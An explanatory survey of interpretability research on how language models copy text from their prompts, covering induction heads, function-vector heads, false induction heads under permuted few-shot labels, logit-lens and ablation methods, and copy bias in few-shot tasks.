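# When copying from the prompt overrides the meaning of the task in language models

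## How language models copy from their prompts

A large language model is a neural network that continues a given text, called the prompt, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The prompt may contain a question, instructions, documents or worked examples. Much of the model's usefulness comes from in-context learning, which is the ability to do a task from examples or other information in the prompt without any change to the model's weights. Part of this ability is repetition. A name or label from earlier in the prompt often belongs in the answer, and models contain components that find such text and repeat it. Sometimes these components repeat text when the task requires something else, and the model then gives a wrong answer to a question it answers correctly when the prompt contains only the question.

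GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter model from 2019, completes "iPhone was developed by" with "Apple". In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) put a false statement before the sentence, so that the prompt read "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They built 10,000 prompts on this pattern, and GPT-2 small gave the false word a higher probability than the true one in 96 percent of them.

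That figure includes cases that should have been excluded. Ortu and colleagues meant to use only facts that the model gets right when asked about them alone, but Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* that GPT-2 small ranked the true word first in only 5,179 of the 10,000 cases. This has little effect on the result. Even if all of the roughly 400 exceptions were among those 5,179 cases, the false word would still have won in about 92 percent of them.

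The model may answer "Google" because the word "Redefine" asks it to, in which case it has made no mistake. Dotsinski and colleagues suspected instead that the model finishes a repeated sentence the way it ended the first time. When they kept the false statement but turned the second sentence into a question ("What company developed iPhone? Answer:"), the model's score for the false word fell markedly, which suggests that much of the effect came from the word-for-word repetition. They had also predicted that replacing "Redefine" with "Verify" or "Fact Check" would make no difference, but that change lowered the false word's score too. So copying alone does not explain the iPhone result. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) describe a case without any instruction. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from 2024, confidently completes "Greece is located on the continent of". When the true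 but irrelevant sentence "Japan is in Asia" comes first, the model's score for "Asia" rises, an effect they call contextual entrainment.

The claim that copying overrides meaning in such cases means that two routes through the network run at the same time. One recalls who made the iPhone and raises the score of "Apple". The other finds the earlier sentence and raises the score of "Google" by more. If this is right, the model still has the correct answer, and weakening the copying route should make it give that answer. Testing this requires some knowledge of the network's parts.

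### The parts that matter

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (768 in GPT-2 small). This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running state at each token position that every layer adds its output to. Each layer has a feed-forward block and an attention block. The feed-forward block processes each position separately, and earlier research traced much of the recall of facts to these blocks. The attention block consists of attention heads, of which GPT-2 small has 12 per layer and 144 in total. At each token, a head takes information from earlier tokens and adds a result to the residual stream. Heads allow the word "Google" in the first sentence to affect a prediction at the end of the second.

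An attention head compares vectors to determine where to read. It computes a query from the current position and a key from each position it may read from. The better a key matches the query, the larger the share of attention that position receives, and the shares add up to one. The head then writes a mixture of what it read, weighted by those shares. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that one set of weights determines where the head reads and a separate set determines what it writes. A head that attends to a word can therefore either raise or lower the probability that the model outputs that word.

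After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by an output matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a logit, a raw score that the model then converts into a probability. Layers only add to the stream, so the final logit of "Google" is a sum of contributions from the heads and feed-forward blocks, apart from a rescaling step called layer normalisation. Researchers can therefore estimate how much a single head contributed to "Google" and how much to "Apple". The logit margin is the logit of the correct token minus the logit of the copied, wrong token, so it is negative when the copied token has the higher logit.

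### The induction circuit

Suppose a text runs A B … A and the model has to predict the next token. B is a good guess because it followed A earlier. A single attention head working on the bare tokens cannot make this guess, because it compares only the current position with the position it reads from, and the token B contains no information about the token before it. Elhage and colleagues analyzed a small model with two attention layers and no feed-forward blocks, and found that it solves the problem with two heads in sequence.

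The first is a previous-token head in layer one. At every position, it attends mostly to the token just before and writes information about that token into the residual stream. The position of B then encodes both that its token is B and that the token before it was A.

The second head, in layer two, is the induction head. At the second A, its query encodes "A". Its keys are computed from the residual stream after the first layer and reflect which token came before each position. The key at B matches the query because B follows the earlier A, so the head attends to B. The head then raises the logit of the token it attends to, which makes B a more likely continuation. If there is no earlier A, the head attends to the first token of the text and has almost no effect.

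The same steps lead to "Google" on the iPhone prompt. The final token is "by". An earlier "by" comes right before "Google", so "Google" carries information about that "by". Ortu and colleagues found that the most active heads at the final position attend to the false word. But some of those heads lower the word's score, so the attention pattern alone would not have shown whether each head raises or lowers it.

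The circuit works the same way whatever A and B mean. This helps when a novel keeps mentioning the Dursleys, because the model receives the name in several pieces and couldn't complete it from general knowledge of English. It is a weakness in the iPhone prompt, where a false statement is as good a match as a true one.

Larger models have looser versions of induction heads. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe heads that match several preceding tokens at once. They suggest that other heads match tokens that are only similar, so that a pair resembling A B is enough for the head to predict B. They propose that induction heads drive most in-context learning, but later work disputes this. Researchers also use the name for related heads, such as false induction heads, which attend to wrong labels in a prompt's worked examples and promote them.

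### Finding the heads that copy

Analysing weights by hand is feasible in a two-layer model but very laborious in one with a thousand heads, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head must show prefix matching (it attends to the token that followed the current token at its previous occurrence) and copying (it raises the logit of the token it attends to).

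The tokens in this definition need to be random. In ordinary text, a head might attend to "cars" after "vintage" because the two words often go together, whatever came earlier in the passage. Random tokens have no grammar, topic or common phrasing, so the next token is predictable only if the sequence has occurred before.

For the prefix-matching half there is a standard score. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, write it out for a sequence of s random tokens followed by the same sequence again, without its last token:

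score = (1 / (s − 1)) × sum, for i from 1 to s − 1, of A(s + i, i + 1)

Here A(s + i, i + 1) is the share of attention that the head puts on position i + 1 from position s + i. Position s + i holds the second appearance of the i-th token, and position i + 1 comes just after its first appearance. For example, take s = 3 and the text "lamp seven moss lamp seven". An induction head should attend from the second "lamp" to the first "seven", and from the second "seven" to "moss". If a head put 0.9 and 0.7 of its attention on those tokens (invented values), it would score 0.8.

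In practice the sequences are longer. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, use 50 random tokens, repeat them once and average over 1,000 such sequences. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, use four copies of a 50-token sequence. In Llama-3-8B, a model from 2024, they found that about 3 percent of heads scored 0.3 or above, and a few scored as high as 0.98. The scores form a continuum, so the cutoff for counting a head as an induction head is partly a matter of choice. Yin and Steinhardt take the top 2 percent.

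A high score is also weaker evidence than the name "induction head" suggests. It measures only attention, not whether the head raises the attended token's logit. Crosbie and Shutova argue that the score suffices in practice, but they call their heads "behavioural" induction heads and add that identifying a true one requires verifying its mechanism. Elhage and colleagues did this for their two-layer model by examining the weights. They confirmed that the second-layer heads use the previous-token head's output, that they match identical tokens, and that their output favours the attended token. Olsson and colleagues then showed that in small attention-only models the behavioural scores agree well with measurements on the weights. Most of the evidence on copying errors comes from models with several billion parameters, for which researchers generally observe the behaviour and infer the mechanism.

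### Heads that carry the task

Copying cannot solve every task. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model has to produce "Cairo", which does not appear in the prompt. To do so, it must infer from the demonstrations (the example pairs of input and answer) that the task is to name capitals. Şahin and colleagues call tasks whose answer is not in the prompt abstractive, unlike extractive tasks, whose answer is.

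Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, went looking for the heads that carry this information. They first ran a model on many intact prompts for one task and recorded each head's average output at the last token. Then they shuffled the answers among the demonstrations, so that Greece might go with Beijing, and the prompt no longer showed the task. While the model processed a shuffled prompt, they replaced one head's output with that head's average from the intact prompts and measured what happened to the correct answer:

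score of a head = P(correct answer, with the average inserted) − P(correct answer, shuffled prompt as it stands)

If "Cairo" had a probability of 0.20 on the shuffled prompt and 0.35 after the insertion (again invented values), the head would score 0.15. Averaging this score over many prompts and tasks identifies function-vector heads, whose output carries a compact representation of the task shown by the demonstrations. Hendel and colleagues arrived at a similar idea the same year. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extends the procedure to prompts that present a task by means other than demonstrations.

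In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, Todd and colleagues took the ten highest-scoring heads out of 448 and summed their average outputs for a task to get the task's function vector. Across six tasks, adding this vector to the residual stream in layer 9 raised accuracy from 39.1 to 90.8 percent on shuffled prompts and from 5.5 to 57.5 percent on prompts with no demonstrations. Both results cover only questions that GPT-J gets right when it has ten intact demonstrations, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. The gains are still large for ten heads and hard to explain as copying, because the prompts without demonstrations contain no example answers to copy.

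Function-vector heads are related to induction heads but distinct from them. The ten function-vector heads in GPT-J attend mainly to the answers in the demonstrations, as an induction head would, but some of them do not show the induction pattern on other repeated text. Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2 percent of heads of each kind in twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The two groups shared no heads in seven of the models and overlapped by 5 to 15 percent in the other five. In most models, however, the function-vector heads scored around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Removing the heads that rank highest for induction may therefore also remove some of the model's capacity to carry task information.

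### Reading and removing components

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, lets researchers observe the competition before the last layer. A model normally applies its output matrix to the residual stream only after that layer. The logit lens applies the matrix at an intermediate layer to get a provisional prediction, as if the model had to answer there.

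Ortu and colleagues used the logit lens to follow the true word, "Apple", and the false word, "Google", through GPT-2 small. At the final position, the average logits of both words start below 1 and climb to around 15. The false word pulls ahead after the fifth layer, and its lead keeps growing. The true word's logit also rises throughout but ends up lower, which is the best support in their study for the idea of two routes. They also traced the true word to the subject ("iPhone") in the early layers and the false word to its own position in the first sentence. However, Dotsinski and colleagues did not find the true answer concentrated at the subject in Pythia 6.9B, a larger model from 2023. The lens is known to be weaker in early layers, where the residual stream may not yet be in a form that the output matrix can translate, so a low logit there does not prove that the information is absent.

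Researchers can only observe a model with the logit lens. To find out whether a head causes an error, they remove its contribution and run the model again, which they call ablation. Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero. Niu and colleagues do this to the heads behind contextual entrainment, and Olsson and colleagues compare it to knocking out a gene. Mean ablation replaces the output with the head's average over some reference text. Crosbie and Shutova, for instance, use averages from 500 long samples of unrelated English sentences.

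Zeroing a head's output can disrupt later layers, because they were trained with the head's usual output, which is not zero. For example, a neuron in a later feed-forward block might be active whenever its total input is above 0. If one head supplies +2 on practically any text and the rest of the model supplies −1.5 on a particular text, the neuron is active at +0.5. Zeroing the head drops the input to −1.5, which turns the neuron off and breaks whatever depended on it, even though the head may have contributed only a constant to that computation. Olsson and colleagues warn of this problem, and it is why Yin and Steinhardt prefer mean ablation, which would leave the +2 in place. They report that their findings also hold under other methods. Ablation can also understate a head's importance if a second head does the same job well enough alone. A common safeguard is to remove the same number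 of random heads for comparison. Crosbie and Shutova draw theirs from the same layers as the induction heads, so that damage from disturbing a particular depth of the network shows up in both conditions.

An example with small, invented numbers is the easiest way to show what a successful ablation looks like. We treat the head's effect as a simple addition to the final logits and ignore anything that later layers do with its output.

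| | Logit of "Apple" | Logit of "Google" | Logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| All other components | 12.0 | 9.5 | +2.5 |
| One copying head | 0.0 | 4.0 | −4.0 |
| Intact model | 12.0 | 13.5 | −1.5 |
| Copying head set to zero | 12.0 | 9.5 | +2.5 |
| Copying head set to its average (0.5 for "Google") | 12.0 | 10.0 | +2.0 |

The intact model favors "Google", which has about 82 percent of the probability if only these two words are counted. "Apple" gets 92 percent when the head's output is set to zero and 88 percent when it is replaced with its average. The answer changes even though the logit of "Apple" stays the same, so the model has not become better at recalling who made the iPhone. If the head had contributed 4.0 to a lead of 6.0, removing it would have narrowed the lead to 2.0 without correcting the answer. Studies that report only accuracy can therefore miss a real effect on the margin.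 If the earlier sentence in the prompt had been true and the rest of the model had slightly favored a wrong name, the same head would have supplied the right answer, and removing it would have caused the error.

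## Following wrong labels in few-shot examples

A few-shot classification prompt lists several texts with their labels and ends with an unlabeled text. Suppose the texts are news articles, and the writer of the prompt labels every business story "Sci/Tech", every science story "World", every world story "Sports" and every sports story "Business". If the last article is about a bank merger, its label is "Business" according to the usual meaning of the words, but "Sci/Tech" according to the pattern in the labeled examples.

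In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) measured how much demonstrations with wrong labels lower a model's accuracy. They were partly concerned about programming, where a model given badly written or insecure code tends to produce more of it. They suspected that the model computes the right answer at some stage and that later processing replaces it.

They used 14 text-classification datasets covering sentiment, hate speech, paraphrases, logical entailment and topics. Their 11 models are old: GPT2-XL (2019, 1.5 billion parameters), GPT-J (2021, 6 billion), GPT-NeoX (2022, 20 billion), four Pythia models and Llama-2-7B (all 2023), and versions of the first three with extra training in following instructions. For each model and dataset, they sampled 1,000 prompts with up to 40 demonstrations, or up to 20 for GPT2-XL, which only takes shorter prompts. They permuted the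 labels so that all texts of a class within a prompt had the same wrong label. They always scored the model's answer against the true label.

Models often give one label word a higher probability regardless of the text, and the accuracy measure corrects for this. In a task with two labels, an answer counts as correct if the probability of the correct label is above that label's median over the dataset. For example, if a model's median probability for "True" is 0.7 (an invented value), the model must give "True" a probability above 0.7 to be counted as correct on a text whose label is "True".

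With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J's average accuracy fell from 65.5 percent with correct labels to 37.4 percent with permuted labels. The drop was 15 percentage points when every label was random and 12 points when half the labels were correct and half permuted. On most datasets, the gap between correct and permuted labels grew as the prompt got longer.

An earlier study, *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), had suggested that wrong labels do little harm. Replacing the labels in 16 demonstrations with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points. The study tested six models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters on 26 datasets, and prompted each model in two ways. The set of labels did matter. When random English words replaced the task's own labels, scores fell by 5 to 16 points for models prompted to predict the label directly.

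The two results conflict less than they seem to. A random label is right half the time in a two-label task, so it misleads less than a permuted one. When predicting the label directly, some of the models, including GPT-J, also did no better than guessing on many classification datasets even with correct labels, so they had little accuracy to lose. GPT-J was also an exception in the earlier study, where its classification performance fell by nearly 10 percent when all the labels were wrong. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) later found that the accuracy of seven models of about a billion parameters varied considerably with the share of correct labels, which they note contradicts Min and colleagues.

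### Copying or confusion

A model could lose accuracy because it copies the wrong labels, or because contradictory demonstrations confuse it and it picks labels at random. In a two-label task, a single wrong answer doesn't show which happened, because there is only one wrong label. Halawi and colleagues therefore looked at nine datasets with three or more labels. In the bank merger example, a model that copies would choose "Sci/Tech", while a confused model would choose "World" and "Sports" about as often as "Sci/Tech".

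They counted how often GPT-J chose the permuted label and divided this by the rate expected from guessing, so that datasets with different numbers of labels could be compared. The resulting score rose steadily with the number of demonstrations and had doubled by 40 demonstrations. So GPT-J's errors shifted toward the specific wrong label that matched the pattern in the demonstrations.

Confusion seems to play a larger part in a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 2024. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave it eight news articles labeled with consistently wrong topics. The model chose the true topic for 43.9 percent of the test articles, down from 85.6 percent with correct demonstrations. It chose the topic that matched the demonstrations' labeling for only 20.8 percent, which leaves about 35 percent for the two remaining topics. Eight demonstrations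 may be too few, because with four topics the model sees each wrong label only about twice.

### Critical layers

Halawi and colleagues applied the logit lens after every layer to find out where the wrong labels take effect. In the early layers, accuracy changed in much the same way whether the demonstrations were right or wrong. After that, it generally kept rising with correct labels but started to fall with permuted ones. They call the layers where accuracy diverges the critical layers.

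The split point is the layer at which the accuracy gap first reaches half its final size. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, it falls between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. It falls around layer 9 in Pythia-6.9B and between layers 13 and 17 in Llama-2-7B. Sentiment analysis and topic classification have little in common, so a split at the same depth suggests that the same components are involved in both.

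If later layers make predictions worse, stopping early should help, and it usually did. With permuted labels, the prediction after GPT-J's layer 16 was better than the final one on all but one dataset. In Llama-2-7B, the prediction after layer 19 was better on all 14. Halawi and colleagues call this overthinking. The benefit of stopping early was less consistent in other models. Pythia-12B, for instance, did better when stopped early on 11 of 16 tasks, a count that includes two toy tasks.

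The effect also depended on the prompt format. On SST-2, a dataset of film reviews, GPT-J's accuracy rose and then fell in 10 of 15 formats. Four did not show this pattern, and one gave poor results even with correct labels. Halawi and colleagues also report that stopping at the critical layer helped on most datasets when the labels were correct, so some of the benefit may be unrelated to copying.

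The layer result holds for at least one newer model, Llama-3-8B, from 2024. In *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) tested models including Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. When the context was harmful, accuracy peaked at an intermediate layer and then dropped on all their tasks. They did not test individual heads.

Halawi and colleagues next asked which part of the late layers is responsible. They set either all attention heads or all feed-forward blocks to zero after layer 16 in GPT-J, layer 30 in GPT2-XL and layer 32 in GPT-NeoX. The table shows average accuracy in percent, with standard errors of about 1.5 points.

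| Model | Permuted labels: intact | Permuted labels: no late heads | Permuted labels: no late feed-forward blocks | Correct labels: intact | Correct labels: no late heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.6 | 38.0 | 65.5 | 64.5 |
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 46.1 | 42.9 | 54.2 | 54.1 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 61.7 | 60.9 |

In GPT-J, removing the late heads recovers about ten points, almost exactly as much as removing the late layers altogether (47.7 percent). Removing the feed-forward blocks has almost no effect. GPT2-XL shows the same pattern with a smaller gain. In GPT-NeoX, the largest of the three, removing the late heads does not help.

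One possible reason is that the ablation started at too late a layer in GPT-NeoX. In the instruction-tuned version of that model, the accuracies separate at layers 10 to 13. If the original separates at a similar depth, the ablation left some twenty layers of potential copying heads in place. Halawi and colleagues did not test this explanation. The evidence that late attention heads make the model follow wrong labels is strong for GPT-J, moderate for GPT2-XL and missing for GPT-NeoX.

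### False induction heads

Halawi and colleagues then looked for individual heads that could cause the copying. They used a toy task in which the model sorts words into plants or vegetables, sports, and animals. In one permuted prompt, "tomato", "garlic" and "kale" all have the label "sport", and the model has to classify "beet". They define a false induction head by three properties.

It is label-attending, meaning it concentrates its attention on the labels in the demonstrations. An ordinary induction head can do this too, because the prompt ends with a colon and each earlier colon comes right before a label. But this alone doesn't make it favor one label over another.

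The head is also class-sensitive. When the model has to classify "beet", the head attends to the labels after "tomato", "garlic" and "kale" but not to the label after "hockey". This requires information about what kind of thing came before each label, so matching colons is not enough. Halawi and colleagues suggest that this information becomes available only after several layers, which would explain why these heads are in the later layers of the network.

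Finally, it is label-promoting: it raises the logits of the labels it attends to, in this case "sport".

The first two properties go into a single score. Halawi and colleagues call it a prefix-matching score, but it differs from the standard one for repeated random tokens, because it compares classes instead of identical tokens:

score = (attention to labels after inputs of the same class) − (attention to labels after inputs of other classes) / (number of labels − 1)

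Suppose there are three labels, and a head puts 0.6 of its attention on the labels after other vegetables, a total of 0.2 on the labels after sports and animals, and the remaining 0.2 on other tokens. Its score is 0.6 − 0.2/2 = 0.5. A head that puts 0.3 on the labels of each class gives labels more attention overall, but its score is 0.3 − 0.6/2 = 0. Because of the division, a head with no preference among the classes scores zero, however many classes there are.

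This formula does not depend on whether the labels are wrong. Given correct demonstrations, a head that matches vegetables with vegetables would attend to "plant/vegetable" and, if it promotes what it attends to, support the right answer. "False" in the name therefore describes the labels in the prompt, and the head may be doing exactly the same thing whether they are right or wrong.

In GPT2-XL, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, the scores are low in early layers and rise around the critical layers. This fits the hypothesis, but a correlation across layers can't show that the heads cause the errors.

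### Removing five heads from GPT-J

To test causation, Halawi and colleagues zeroed the outputs of the five GPT-J heads with the highest scores on the toy task, about 1 percent of the model's heads. On the 14 real datasets, this shrank the accuracy gap between correct and permuted labels by an average of 38.9 percent. Removing five random heads barely improved accuracy under wrong labels and sometimes widened the gap.

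Accuracy with correct labels fell by only 1.3 points on average. Even if the same heads help when the labels are right, the rest of the model usually favors the right label anyway, and later ablation studies suggest that few-shot accuracy depends mainly on function-vector heads.

The most convincing part of this result is that the heads were chosen using a task about vegetables, sports and animals but still mattered for film reviews and news. If the researchers had picked heads separately for each dataset, they might have found five that helped there by chance. The effect was smaller for other kinds of wrong labels. The gap shrank by 31 percent with random labels and by 15 percent with half-correct ones.

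These five heads may account for most of what the late heads contribute. Removing all 192 heads after layer 16 reduces GPT-J's average gap in the table from 28.1 to 16.9 points, or by 40 percent, which is hardly more than removing the five heads does. The comparison is rough because the figure for the five heads averages the percentage reductions of the individual datasets, while the 40 percent is calculated from the average gaps.

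To test whether the heads promote the labels they attend to, Halawi and colleagues applied the logit lens to each head's output separately and compared its effect on the permuted label with its effect on the correct one. On average, the five heads raised the permuted label's logit by 6.5 more than the correct label's. For 100 random sets of five heads, the average difference was −0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.41. They measured this on the same toy task that they had used to select the heads, so it does not show how strongly the heads favor wrong labels on other tasks.

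About 60 percent of the gap remains after the ablation. On the toy task, removing 15, 35 or 75 heads helped more than removing five, so some of the remainder probably comes from weaker heads of the same kind. Another part must arise earlier, because GPT-J still has a 16-point gap when all layers after 16 are removed, with 64.0 percent accuracy for correct labels and 47.7 percent for permuted ones. Zero ablation may also have hidden some of the benefit, and Halawi and colleagues suggest mean ablation for future work.

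The five-head test covered only GPT-J. In GPT-NeoX, head scores also rise at the expected depth, but removing the late heads did not improve accuracy, so the GPT-J result may not hold even for another model of the same period.

*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) gives a somewhat different picture of what induction heads do with labels in Llama-3-8B. The paper scores every head separately for recognizing the set of possible labels and for working out which label fits the text, then compares the results with the usual induction scores. The top 10 percent of induction heads ranked, on average, around the top 20 percent for recognizing the label set but only around the top 50 percent for choosing the right label.

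On this account, a typical induction head in a sentiment prompt makes both "positive" and "negative" more likely and does little to decide between them. Yang and colleagues argue that this reconciles reports that induction heads help with reports that they mislead. But the account probably doesn't describe the five GPT-J heads. Halawi and colleagues selected those heads because they treat the labels differently, and a head that raised all labels equally would not favor the permuted one by 6.5 logits.

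### Is following flipped labels an error?

Following the wrong labels is arguably not a failure. If 40 demonstrations all follow the same strange rule, the writer of the prompt probably wants the model to follow it. A person who saw every business story filed under "Sci/Tech" might well file the bank merger there too. Halawi and colleagues scored the answers against the ordinary meaning of the labels, but the same answers would count as successful in-context learning if they were scored against the permuted labels.

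Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) take this second view in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*. They gave models 16 demonstrations per class for tasks such as sentiment analysis, with the two labels swapped, and scored the answers against the true labels. A model that followed the demonstrations perfectly would score 0 percent, while one that ignored them would keep its usual accuracy. They describe low scores as showing an ability to override what the model learned in training.

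The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022, fell from 90.3 to 22.5 percent. For the original GPT-3 models from 2020, with up to 175 billion parameters, accuracy fell no lower than chance (50 percent). Among Google's PaLM models from 2022, it fell as low as 31 percent, but the instruction-tuned versions did not fall below chance even when all the labels were wrong. Wei and colleagues conclude that only large models can adopt flipped labels, and that instruction tuning makes models rely more on the usual meaning of the labels.

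Later results on small models are mixed, but they all show that flipped labels have an effect. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that flipping usually lowers accuracy significantly, in experiments that include LLaMA and Falcon models. In Krishna Kumar's tests, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on film reviews fell from 92.5 to 47.4 percent with eight demonstrations. This is about chance, so the model no longer followed the labels' usual meaning but had not adopted the new one. One flipped demonstration had lowered its accuracy on sentiment tasks by only 5 to 10 points, and the loss grew with each increase in the number of demonstrations, so a longer prompt might have reduced accuracy further.

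Krishna Kumar draws the stronger conclusion that models with 1 to 12 billion parameters cannot learn flipped labels at all, based on a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. But this rate counts predictions that match both the true label and the flipped one. The two labels always differ, so a model of any size would score zero, and the useful evidence is in the accuracies.

Wang and colleagues report the opposite for models of about a billion parameters. When they scored answers against the flipped labels, all seven models did better with demonstrations than without them. But with two labels, a model that gets 80 percent right under the usual labels starts at 20 percent under flipped ones, so it can gain 30 points just by falling to chance. Such a gain is compatible with what Wei and colleagues found in small models. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) provides a clearer counterexample,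 an 8-billion-parameter model that did flip its answers on tasks with a fixed set of answers when it reasoned in writing first. Size is therefore unlikely to be the only factor.

Halawi and colleagues considered one version of the objection, that the model may treat "Positive" and "Negative" as arbitrary names and simply learn which name goes with which kind of review. If so, "A" and "B" should work just as well, and the predictions at each layer should look the same. Accuracy declined in the late layers with both sets of labels, but the earlier layers did better than chance only with "Positive" and "Negative".

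This control shows that the earlier layers use the meaning of the labels and that later layers change the result. It does not show that the change is a mistake, because a model that correctly followed an instruction to swap the labels might also start with the usual label and change it later.

Following random labels is harder to defend as learning a new task, because there is no rule to learn. A sensible response would be to ignore how the examples pair inputs with labels and go by the meaning of the words. But the models in the study again did better when stopped early than when run to the end, and removing the five heads from GPT-J reduced the gap. Because the late layers make the answers worse here without following any consistent rule, the random-label results are better evidence of an error than the permuted-label results, even though the loss of accuracy is only about half as large.

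The same kind of mechanism can be useful when the labels are consistent. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave models sums whose answers were always one too high, such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, and then asked for 3+3. All six models sometimes answered 7, and did so more often when given more examples. They could not have succeeded just by repeating an earlier answer, because the main evaluation excluded cases where the required answer had already appeared in the prompt.

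In Gemma-2 9B, a model from 2024, Ye and colleagues found six attention heads in the late layers that contribute the extra +1. At the last equals sign, these heads attend to the answers of the earlier sums, much as a false induction head attends to earlier labels. When the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with those from a prompt with ordinary sums, the model's accuracy on the off-by-one task dropped from 86 percent to zero, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect.

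Ye and colleagues suggest that permuted labels work in a similar way. The model first classifies the article as "Business" and then applies a rule that turns "Business" into "Sci/Tech", just as Gemma first computes 6 and then adds one. They did not test the five GPT-J heads, so this is an analogy between mechanisms in different models. The six heads in Gemma also contributed to a letter-shifting cipher and to addition in base 8, and they warn that removing such heads to make a model more truthful could damage useful abilities.

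Letting the context override prior knowledge can make a model more accurate. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tests versions of Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4 on counting tasks where the correct count conflicts with what the models learned about the world. Without demonstrations, the models gave many correct answers a probability near zero. With 16 demonstrations, those probabilities rose substantially, while results on ordinary images stayed largely the same.

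Wynn and colleagues describe a case where following wrong labels would do harm. A busy nurse marks a non-urgent patient as urgent in one of the demonstrations, and the model adopts the mistake. Their safeguard stops the computation at the first layer where the model's confidence in a label reaches a threshold. If no layer reaches it, the model answers without the demonstrations. To set the threshold, they need a separate set of examples with answers known to be correct, so someone has to decide beforehand whether "urgent" should keep its usual meaning.

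## Repeating an example's answer instead of working out a new one

In the prompt "Dolphin → 2, Beautiful → 5, Octopus →", each number is the vowel count of the word before it. The correct continuation is 3, but some language models repeat 2 or 5 from the examples, even though the examples are labeled correctly.

The example comes from *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning* by Ali, Wolf and Titov (2026; first preprint 2024). They count an answer as a copying error if it is wrong and matches the answer to one of the demonstrations. This definition depends only on the output, so a model that ignores "Dolphin" but miscounts the vowels in "Octopus" as 2 has also made a copying error.

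The test for these errors used 400 prompts with two demonstrations each, built from dictionary words with one to eight vowels. The three words in a prompt always have different vowel counts, so copying a demonstration's answer never gives the right one. In nine models with up to 8 billion parameters, copied answers made up 38 to 78 percent of vowel-counting errors with two demonstrations and 68 to 91 percent with four.

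Some of these matches must be coincidences. If a model picked at random among the seven wrong counts, it would match one of two demonstration answers 29 percent of the time and one of four up to 57 percent of the time. The models repeated demonstration answers more often than that, but only modestly more often when there were four demonstrations.

The excess is largest with a single demonstration, where copies made up at least 75 percent of errors in eight of the nine models. But a single demonstration may not identify the task. "Dolphin → 2", for example, could equally be a count of syllables. A model that can't tell what the task is may repeat the 2 because it has no better answer, in which case copying hasn't overridden the task's meaning. Ali and colleagues suggest that repeating an answer is a "safer" way for a model to fail than producing a new one.

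Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, encouraged copying by giving all demonstrations the same answer. In one prompt, three example equations have the solution 83, and the equation the model must solve has the solution 16. They tested OLMo 3, a family of models from 2025, at many points during training. The 7-billion-parameter version tended to repeat the answer from the examples. The 32-billion-parameter version solved the new problem more often, but not reliably.

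In a related test, the demonstration answers run 1, 2, 3, but the correct next answer is 8, not 4. The larger model got 81 percent right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0 percent after 2.19 trillion and 82 percent after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary tests, including math word problems, stayed stable, so it had probably not forgotten how to subtract. Wen and colleagues suspect that copying circuits compete with circuits that infer the task, but they measured only the model's answers.

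*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 models on prompts where a nearby demonstration suggests one answer and the rule gives another. About a third of the models preferred the copied answer. Most of the others preferred the answer that followed the rule, and these models were also more accurate.

### Tracing the preference to neurons

Ali and colleagues looked for the cause in individual neurons, mostly in the feed-forward blocks, and not in attention heads. They used integrated gradients, a method for dividing a network's output among its parts. For each prompt on which the model made a copying error, a neuron gets this credit:

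credit = sum over demonstration answers y of w × ∫ from α = 0 to 1 of ∂|P(y | αw) − P(c | αw)| / ∂w dα

Here w is the neuron's normal strength, c is the correct answer, and P(y | αw) is the probability of y when the neuron runs at a fraction α of that strength. For each demonstration, the formula adds up the small changes in the gap between the demonstration's answer and the correct one as the neuron's strength rises from zero to normal. It then sums these totals across demonstrations. Ali and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 steps.

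Suppose that "2" is 0.05 more probable than "3" with the neuron set to zero and 0.25 more probable with it at normal strength (invented values). The neuron's credit for "2" is then 0.20. Because only this neuron changes, its credit is the part of the gap that would disappear without it.

The score measures copying only indirectly. Because of the absolute value, a neuron that makes "3" more probable relative to "5" also gets credit if "3" was already ahead of "5". The published formula also rescales each neuron's credits before averaging over prompts, so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, which discards their size and sign. The evidence that the selected neurons matter therefore has to come from removing them.

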